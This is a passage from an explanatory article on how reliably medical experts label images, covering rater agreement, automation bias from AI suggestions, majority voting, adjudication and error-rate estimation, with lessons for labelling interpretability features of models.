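| Tumour cells lined up around dead tissue | 6% | 91% | 0.18 |
| Dead tissue (necrosis) | 34% | 61% | 0.14 |
| Extra blood vessels | 32% | 61% | 0.11 |
| Overgrown vessel linings | 25% | 67% | 0.11 |
| Increased cell division | 22% | 67% | 0.03 |

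Raters agreed equally often about densely packed cells and about tumour cells lined up around dead tissue. Kappa is 0.69 for densely packed cells but 0.18 for the lined-up tumour cells, because hardly anyone reported the second finding.

Raters reported necrosis in a third of readings, so rarity can't explain their weak agreement on it. They agreed 61% of the time, when chance alone would give 55%. For cell division, the answers were almost unrelated to the image. Raters reported varied cell shapes and dense cells about equally often, so rarity also can't explain why they agreed so much less on varied cell shapes.

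Differences in training probably explain part of the disagreement. The six senior raters reported increased cell division in 12 of 180 readings, which leaves 67 of 180 for the six residents. For necrosis, the counts were 35 for the seniors and 89 for the residents. The two groups seem to have had very different thresholds, so a panel of seniors might have agreed better, but Sippl and colleagues don't report kappas for the seniors alone.

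The same raters also judged images from a new laser microscope that imitates the usual stain. None of them had used it before or received any training for the study. Kappa for densely packed cells fell from 0.69 to 0.19, although they reported the finding nearly as often. The two kinds of image came from different pieces of each tumour, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that a pathologist's reliability on ordinary slides may not carry over to artificial images, such as the generated patches that Kim and colleagues showed their labellers.

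### Models that inherit the disagreement

Disagreement between experts also affects models trained on their labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently annotate the same patient data. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's annotations and ran all 11 models on patients from another hospital's database. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. The models disagreed more about which patients to discharge (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about which would die (0.267).

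All the consultants were experienced, and the researchers found no clear "super expert" whose labels could have replaced everyone else's. Some of the disagreement may come from training, since models trained on small sets of annotated cases can amplify minor differences. But someone using one of these models would have had no sign that a different consultant's labels would have led to different decisions.

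Zafeiriou and colleagues' named prostate features could have the same problem, because three other pathologists might have outlined the patterns differently. An auditor who looked up "cribriform glands" could be examining a different set of features, depending on which pathologists had outlined the patterns.

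## Mammograms and second opinions: what a suggested answer does to an expert's judgment

The pathologists who disagreed about breast biopsies and rectal nodules had at least formed their own opinions. An expert who reviews automatic labels sees the model's answer first, which can bias the review in two ways. Anchoring pulls a person's judgment toward a suggestion they have already seen, whether it came from a person or a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. The two overlap when the suggestion comes from a machine.

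### Radiologists and a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category with every mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 deliberately wrong.

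| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

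The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. But if the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 25 right, while someone who copied every suggestion would get 28. The very experienced radiologists would do about as well as the copier.

Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. Most hospitals also wouldn't accept an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a reason for further research rather than proof of harm.

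### What later trials found

Trials from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that wrong suggestions mislead clinicians. They are less clear about how much experience protects them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The readings without AI provide a baseline, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the bias,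 especially since Dratsch's experts were not.

Training in how AI fails doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The drop on the three flawed cases was probably larger, because the average includes three cases with good advice.

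The researchers planted these errors, so the trial measures what physicians do with a wrong answer, regardless of how often they would get one. It therefore matters little that GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would make fewer mistakes on such cases.

Pathologists also move towards an AI's answer when the task is to estimate a number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue patches were tumour cells. They did this alone and then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. A common measure of influence in such experiments is the weight of advice:

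weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure and was smaller for more experienced pathologists.

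The AI made the estimates more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist switched from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the AI was. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the chance that a wrong suggestion would mislead a pathologist who had been right was higher.

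These figures may overstate the AI's influence, because Rosbach and colleagues had no second reading without AI to compare with. People change their answers on a second reading anyway, as pathologists often did with breast biopsies. And if the AI is roughly right, a pathologist who just looks again more carefully will also end up closer to its answer.

### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Joann Elmore, who led the breast biopsy study, and her colleagues addressed this problem in a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). Melanocytic lesions are growths of the skin's pigment cells, ranging from harmless moles to melanoma, and the trial used five classes of increasing severity. Each of 149 dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin) diagnosed 18 biopsies, then diagnosed the same 18 again at least a year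 later, without knowing they had seen them before.

In the second round, the researchers showed participants another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the cases. The diagnosis was genuine, but the researchers always picked one that was more or less severe than the participant's first answer. For the remaining cases, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available. Those cases show how often people change their minds without any suggestion.

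Participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis if they had seen a more severe one (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe diagnosis if they had seen a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20% of second diagnoses would be more severe than the first without a suggestion, seeing a more severe diagnosis would raise that to about 30%.

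Changing a diagnosis after seeing a colleague's opinion can be sensible, because the colleague may be right. The most telling cases are therefore those where the participant's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis, since any other class was then wrong by that standard. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that seeing a more severe diagnosis made participants 1.96 times as likely to raise the severity of a correct diagnosis and 1.46 times as likely to raise that of an incorrect one. Participants weren't necessarily easier to persuade to change correct diagnoses, because the two confidence intervals overlap. People also probably abandon correct diagnoses less often to begin with, so the same absolute increase produces a larger ratio.

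Participants were poor judges of how easily they were swayed. Before the trial, 31% said they don't consider earlier reports. MDedge reports that a less severe earlier diagnosis swayed this group about as much as it swayed everyone else. A more severe one made them 1.29 times as likely to raise their own diagnosis, compared with 1.64 times for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. So an expert's assurance that they judged a feature label independently is weak evidence if they had already seen a suggestion.

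The trial exaggerates how often this matters in practice, because the earlier diagnosis always contradicted the participant's own, whereas in a clinic many would agree. Kathleen Kerr, the senior author, speculated in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose. If she is right, the effects may also be large for feature labels, which are often hard too.

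### Why higher agreement is ambiguous

Experts who see the same suggestion will tend to agree with each other more, whether or not it is right. To see how far agreement and accuracy can diverge, suppose two experts have to choose between two labels for each feature. Alone, each picks the correct label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Given a suggestion, each copies it 80% of the time and otherwise decides alone.

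| | Each expert is right | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 80% | 68% |
| Correct suggestion | 96% | 92% |
| Wrong suggestion | 16% | 73% |

Without a suggestion, the experts agree 68% of the time, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). With a wrong suggestion, an expert is right only by deciding alone and getting it right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The experts then agree 0.16² + 0.84² = 73% of the time, more often than without the suggestion, even though each is now usually wrong.

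If 70% of the suggestions are correct, as in Dratsch's 40 mammograms, agreement rises from 68% to about 87%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. In this model, suggestions improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the expert is. Real experts can do better if they reject wrong suggestions more readily than correct ones, so the value of a review depends mostly on how well they tell the two apart.

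A reference standard independent of the suggestions can show which of these things has happened. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) used one in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer by how its glands grow. Fourteen readers, three of them residents, graded 100 biopsies without AI assistance. At least three months later, they graded the same biopsies again, this time with an AI system's proposed grade and a copy of each biopsy on which the system had coloured the growth patterns.

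With AI help, the median agreement between readers rose from 0.737 to 0.859. These are quadratically weighted kappas, in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. That rise alone could mean either that readers had learned from the AI to see the patterns better or that they had copied it. But three specialists with over 20 years' experience had also graded the biopsies, and the readers' median agreement with them rose from 0.799 to 0.872. The AI alone scored 0.854, so copying can't explain why the typical reader with AI help did slightly better than the AI.

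The pattern of improvement fits the simple model fairly well. Nine of the ten readers who had scored below the AI when working alone improved with its help. All four who had scored above it got slightly worse, by at most 0.013.

The readers always worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Bulten and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 87 biopsies that international experts had graded in 2015, before this system existed. Agreement with those experts rose from 0.733 to 0.786, and 11 of the 12 readers improved on these harder cases.

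Experts' reasons for changing an answer tend to be mixed, so asking for them is a poor substitute for a reference standard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer who becomes surer of a label without seeing anything new in the images adds no evidence for it.

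### Reviewing automatic labels

No expert panel has decided what most model features mean, so a study like Bulten's is rarely possible for feature labels. Recorded activations can partly substitute for a panel's verdict, but only if somebody uses the label to predict them. A project that reports only that pathologists confirmed 90% of its automatic labels has measured something closer to the agreement column in the table above than to the accuracy column.

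The best evidence on this kind of review comes from text annotation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance, on 410 annotators recruited online. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with any of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's suggested tags, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

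When annotators worked alone, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the tags GPT-4 had picked. When they saw its suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

"Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest themes when people tagged excerpts alone, with four excerpts, but it had 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated could have drawn quite different conclusions from the two sets of tags.

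Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the reviewed tags, as a careless evaluation might. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds tags people didn't choose or misses tags they did. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against tags from people working alone and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. An interpretability team would inflate its results in the same way if it asked experts to correct automatic labels and then reported how well the automatic labels matched the corrected ones.

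These themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the experiment can't show that the assisted tags were worse. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be swayed as easily. The medical trials suggest that specialists are susceptible too, though often less so. But nearly everyone who labels model features is an inexperienced reader in Dratsch's terms, since even a pathologist who has studied tissue for 20 years may have no experience with features.

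Feature labels have another difficulty that mammograms don't. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category can look for evidence against it in the image, but an automatic label usually comes from the same top-activating examples the expert sees, so it will tend to fit them even if it is wrong about the feature. In the earlier example of a feature for crowded dark nuclei, a pathologist who saw the automatic label "lymphocytes" would find lymphocytes in every top patch and confirm it. Working alone, they might have written the correct label, "densely packed small nuclei".

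Free-text labels probably have this problem too. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts named the topics in a set of texts, a task much closer to feature labelling than choosing tags from a list. Analysts who saw a language model's list of topics anchored on it and came up with different topics from those who hadn't seen one.

A project can measure the problem directly by using Dratsch's method and slipping in some labels that belong to other features. If experts confirm many of those, their other confirmations are weak evidence that the labels are right.

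### The case for suggestions

Experts can still benefit greatly from AI help in real screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and false alarms didn't become more common. This AI was much more accurate than Dratsch's pretend one, so the simple model would predict a benefit.

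The usual argument for giving experts suggested labels is that it saves time, but the evidence is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went to rating the suggestions. Most of Bulten's readers felt that the AI made them faster, but nobody timed them. Suggestions should save more time when experts would otherwise have to write a description from scratch, as with features, but that is a guess.

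A better argument for showing experts a suggested label is that shared vocabulary would remove disagreements that are only about wording. But it would also remove some real disagreement, and readers couldn't tell from the resulting kappa which kind had been removed.

Suggestions can also help experts catch careless errors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physicians'. Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% if they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% if they saw the analysis first. Much of the gain came from fewer very low scores. A suggestion could similarly help a feature labeller by pointing out a structure they had overlooked, such as the fat cells that some of Bauer and colleagues'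 pathologists missed.

Anchoring could still harm feature labelling, even though the physicians in Everett's trial who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well as those who answered first. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. GPT-4 alone scored about 87% on these cases, well above the physicians' 75%, so being pulled towards its answers would usually have helped them. The same pull would do harm on features that a model tends to mislabel. Answering first also leaves a record of what the expert thought before seeing the suggestion, which is an advantage the scores don't reflect.

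The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. When it had already seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The researchers had told it to ignore the physician's answer. A vision-language model that sees an expert's feature label before giving its own is therefore not an independent check on that label.

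Showing experts which suggestions are doubtful may prevent some of the harm. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion, based on the average of ratings from three language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

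Labelling teams could add a similar warning to automatic labels, but it would work only if the models that rate a label don't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the tags from GPT-4 and Llama, which come from different companies, matched each other with an F1 of 0.62. Neither model's tags scored above 0.47 when compared with those of people who worked alone.

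## Retinal photographs: what voting and adjudication repair

Experts who label alone, without seeing a suggested answer, often disagree, so their answers must be combined into one. Two ways to do this are majority vote and adjudication, in which the experts discuss the cases they disagree on. Researchers have compared the two methods on photographs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause vision loss in people with diabetes.

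Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 photographs as showing no retinopathy or a mild, moderate, severe or proliferative form (the last stage, when abnormal new blood vessels grow). The specialists then reviewed any image they had graded differently, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed on a grade.

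By that consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The three specialists had caught 74%, 75% and 82% of them individually, and their majority vote caught 88%. They identified the other 25 only through discussion, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no retinopathy. The majority vote missed a larger share of mild cases, grading 58 of 125 images as healthy. Adjudication changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

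Most changes raised the grade because early signs of disease are easy to overlook. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, looks like a small red dot and may be the only abnormality in the photograph. If only one of three specialists notices it, the majority vote will be wrong, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others.

Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the same images. A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the specialists' consensus. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (69 images). In 39 images, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade in 33 of these. In another 30 images, they disagreed about whether a dot was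 a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

Some disagreements arose because the specialists applied different rules. When grading swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the study's protocol allowed. A vote would have favoured whichever rule more of the panel used. The specialists also found that the standard definitions were unclear in places, for example between moderate and severe disease, and they agreed on more precise ones. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors normally do in practice.

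The specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so the consensus kept any mistake that all three had made. If they all overlooked the same microaneurysm, the image stayed in the healthy group. As with Elmore's breast panel, the individual scores are also somewhat inflated, because the specialists helped to set the standard.

### A small adjudicated set

Adjudication takes a lot of expert time, and Krause and colleagues had about 1.67 million images for training a model to grade retinopathy. They trained the model on grades that took less expert time, and adjudicated a further 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training images, to choose settings such as image resolution.

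The measured benefit of higher image resolution depended on the reference standard. The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, raising the resolution improved the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but seemed to improve it by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. At the lowest resolution, a microaneurysm may cover a single pixel or less. The sharper images probably let the model detect microaneurysms that the majority had missed, which the voted grades then counted as errors.

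The final model graded about as well as an individual specialist. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a significant improvement, but they also enlarged the training data and changed the network's design, so the set's separate contribution is unclear. The resolution result is more useful for feature labelling. A few hundred carefully adjudicated labels could show whether a new labelling method is better, even if adjudicating the rest is impractical.

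### Would another panel agree?

A consensus is less useful if it depends on who is on the panel. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) gave the same 499 retinal images to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel adjudicated in person, and the other four used an online tool that passed each disputed image from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Besides discussing the overall grade, two of the remote panels filled in a rubric about individual signs of disease.

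The remote panels agreed with the in-person panel with quadratically weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Krause's specialists had scored 0.80 to 0.91 on the same measure against their own consensus, so separate panels agreed with each other better than individuals usually agreed with a panel they sat on, although the two studies used different images. The panels that used the rubric needed fewer rounds, probably because the rubric showed the specialists which sign they disagreed about.

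Adjudicated grades therefore seem reliable even when the specialists never meet, though similar training could still lead every panel to the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three experts each choose between two labels for a feature, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

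3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

A majority vote of three experts therefore makes about half as many errors as one expert, and a vote of five would lower the error rate to 5.8%. Voting helps only if each expert is right more often than not. If each expert is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

With free-text labels, two experts who are both wrong may be wrong in different ways. This makes a wrong majority less likely, but the vote will more often produce no majority.

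Independence matters more than the number of experts. In the earlier example of a feature for crowded dark nuclei, every top-activating patch came from a lymph node, so any number of pathologists might have written "lymphocytes". Suppose a certain share of features mislead everyone in this way, and experts err independently on the rest, at whatever rate keeps each person's overall error at 20%.

| Features that mislead everyone | One expert | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of a very large panel |
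|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, a vote of three is wrong on the 10% of features that every expert gets wrong and on 3.4% of the rest, so the error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.034 = 0.131. Adding experts cannot bring it below 10%. In the last row, all errors are shared, so voting does not reduce the error rate.

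The three ophthalmologists in Krause and colleagues' study made errors of both kinds. The middle column of this table shows how a majority vote would perform, given their individual error rates, if their errors were independent.

| | Each ophthalmologist | Vote, if errors were independent | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed moderate or worse disease | 24% to 25% | 15% | 16% |
| False alarms | 0.9% to 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

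Voting removed about a third of the misses, nearly as many as it would have if the graders' errors were independent. But it did not reduce false alarms. The majority vote produced 31, when independent errors would have produced one or two. Twenty of the 31 images showed mild disease, so they were close to the boundary for every grader. Lens artefacts may explain some of the others, because Krause and colleagues found that these artefacts recurred across many images and resembled real lesions.

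The misses may be less independent than they look. Any disease that all three retina specialists overlooked is missing from the reference standard, so the table can't show whether the ophthalmologists missed it too.

### Averaging ratings

When experts give numbers, such as a score from 0 to 100 for how well a label fits an image, a project can average them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliable that average will be:

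reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of experts, and r is the reliability of a single expert, measured as the correlation between two experts' ratings. If r is 0.5, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine experts.

The formula treats each rating as the sum of a part that all the experts share and individual noise. The shared part makes up a fraction r of the variance, and the noise makes up the other 1 − r. Averaging k ratings divides the variance of the noise by k, so the shared part makes up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the average's variance, which is the formula rearranged.

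Shared mistakes raise r. If ten top-activating patches mislead all the experts in the same way, the experts' ratings will correlate more strongly and the formula will predict a more reliable average, even though the average will be no more valid.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

A vote gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from the answers alone. They tried the method on the judgments of five anaesthetists, who had used the same written records to rate 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale.

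How often experts agree with each other can help show who is wrong, even when the right answers are unknown. Suppose pathologists A, B and C each look at many patches and say whether cribriform glands are present. A agrees with B on 68% of patches and with C on 68%, but B and C agree on only 58%. A is probably the most accurate, because B and C each agree with A more than they agree with each other.

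To put a number on this, assume that errors are independent and that each pathologist errs equally often on patches with and without the glands. Let a person's skill be 1 minus twice their error rate, so that perfect accuracy is 1 and guessing is 0. Under these assumptions, the product of two people's skills equals twice their agreement rate minus 1:

- A's skill × B's skill = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
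- A's skill × C's skill = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- B's skill × C's skill = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's skill: 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81. A's skill is therefore 0.9, which means an error rate of 5%. The same method gives B and C error rates of 30%.

Accounting for these rates can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all patches contain the glands, and A answers "present" for a patch while B and C answer "absent". If the glands are present, the probability of this set of answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If they are absent, it is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. Given these answers, the probability that the glands are present is 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 78%, although two of the three pathologists answered "absent".

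Dawid and Skene's full method allows any number of categories and gives each rater a table of error rates, such as how often that person calls a moderate case mild. It starts from the share of votes for each category on each item and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Treat the current probabilities for each item as correct, and use them to estimate how common each category is and how often each rater makes each kind of error.
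2. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item, as in the example with A, B and C.

The method assumes that every item has one true category, that raters' errors are independent once that category is fixed, and that error rates depend only on the category, so every melanoma is equally hard to recognise. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which used a model of this kind to simulate the answers of nine dermatologists, acknowledges that real images of the same condition differ in how ambiguous they are. If B and C tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult patches, the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

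It also needs raters who are right more often than not. In the example, negative skills for A, B and C would fit the agreement rates just as well. A's skill would then be −0.9, which means A would be wrong 95% of the time.

Similar methods exist for experts who draw outlines instead of choosing categories. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, an influential method that weights each person's outline by their estimated sensitivity and specificity. The survey also notes that medical outlines contain systematic bias as well as noise. Reweighting the experts can't remove a bias they all share.

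Dawid and Skene's method needs many answers from each person and, like kappa, fixed categories. A labelling team could use it on answers to "is the named thing in this patch?", but not directly on free-text labels.

### Other ways to run a panel

Experts can also see each other's answers without having to agree. Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*, used this approach to mark lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on 1,018 CT scans:

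1. Four radiologists from different institutions read the scan separately. Each marks the lesions they find as a nodule of at least 3 mm, a smaller nodule, or a lesion that isn't a nodule.
2. Each radiologist then sees all four sets of marks, without names.
3. Working alone again, each radiologist keeps, changes or deletes their own marks, or adds new ones.
4. The database stores all four final opinions.

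All four radiologists agreed on only 928 (35%) of the 2,669 lesions that at least one of them marked as a nodule of at least 3 mm. They had to inspect every nodule that a colleague had marked, so oversight can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. Some of it was about what counts as a nodule. The consortium had deliberately left the word undefined, because it doubted that a verbal definition could capture the range of things radiologists call nodules.

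The public files contain only the final marks, so nobody can use them to measure how much colleagues' marks influenced a radiologist. They also list the four radiologists in a different order from scan to scan, so nobody can estimate each radiologist's error rates by Dawid and Skene's method. A feature-labelling team can avoid both problems by keeping the experts' first answers and giving each expert a consistent code.

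The Delphi method restricts contact between experts further. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give reasons. A facilitator sends back a summary of the answers that omits irrelevant arguments, and the experts answer again. The process ends when everyone agrees or after a fixed number of rounds. The experts stay anonymous and never deal with each other directly, which should make it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. But the facilitator may leave out an observation that would have changed the experts' minds.

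A shared lexicon can prevent some disagreements before anyone answers. BI-RADS, the source of the mammogram grades in Dratsch's experiment, also gives radiologists a standard vocabulary. For example, they describe the shape of a mass as oval, round or irregular, so two people who see the same shape should use the same word. But people who share a vocabulary can still see different things. Brouwer's pathologists all knew what a vessel wall was and still often disagreed about whether a nodule had one.

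Many projects save money by adjudicating only disagreements, as Krause and colleagues did. For *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014), two pathologists separately marked dividing cells on slides. They agreed on 649 and differed on 1,389. Two more observers discussed the disputed cells and accepted 508, which made up 44% of the final set. But these observers didn't search the slides, so any dividing cell that both pathologists missed was left out of the set.

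The same shortcut is riskier when one of the two readers is a model. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* accepted a grade without adjudication for some images if the algorithm and a human grader agreed on it. A labelling team might similarly accept any feature label that an expert and a vision-language model agree on. If the same misleading top-activating examples lead both to the same wrong label, no one will review it.

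### Where specialists don't reach consensus

Even leading specialists sometimes fail to produce a clear majority. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) analysed the votes of 23 internationally recognised experts who assigned one of five grades to each of 87 prostate biopsies. At least two-thirds of the panel (16 or more experts) chose the same grade, the study's definition of consensus, on 51 biopsies (58.6%).

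The organisers had deliberately included difficult cancers, so the experts would probably agree more often on routine biopsies. The experts also voted without discussing the cases, so the study shows how far voting can fail but not how many of the other 36 biopsies they would have settled by discussion.

Discussion might not have helped much with the most common problem, which accounted for 13 of the 36. A slice through the edge of a well-formed gland can look like a poorly formed gland, which would mean a higher grade. On one such biopsy, the panel split 54% to 46%. Further slices of the tissue might have helped more, but the experts saw only photographs.

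### Does forced consensus hide real ambiguity?

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish two reasons why a reference answer may be uncertain. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, for example from careless annotators or unclear instructions, and better training or more annotators can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty arises when the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, and Stutz and colleagues argue that adjudication generally can't resolve it.

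The study used photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses from 419 options. In one case, the two leading candidates from six dermatologists' lists were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One model included both in its top three diagnoses, while another included haemangioma but not melanoma. If a panel had to choose one diagnosis and chose haemangioma, both models would count as correct, even though the second had left out melanoma.

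Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' lists, instead of one reference answer, and checked how often the leading diagnosis changed. The leading diagnosis was clearly unstable in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which set they used as the standard, enough to change how two similar models rank.

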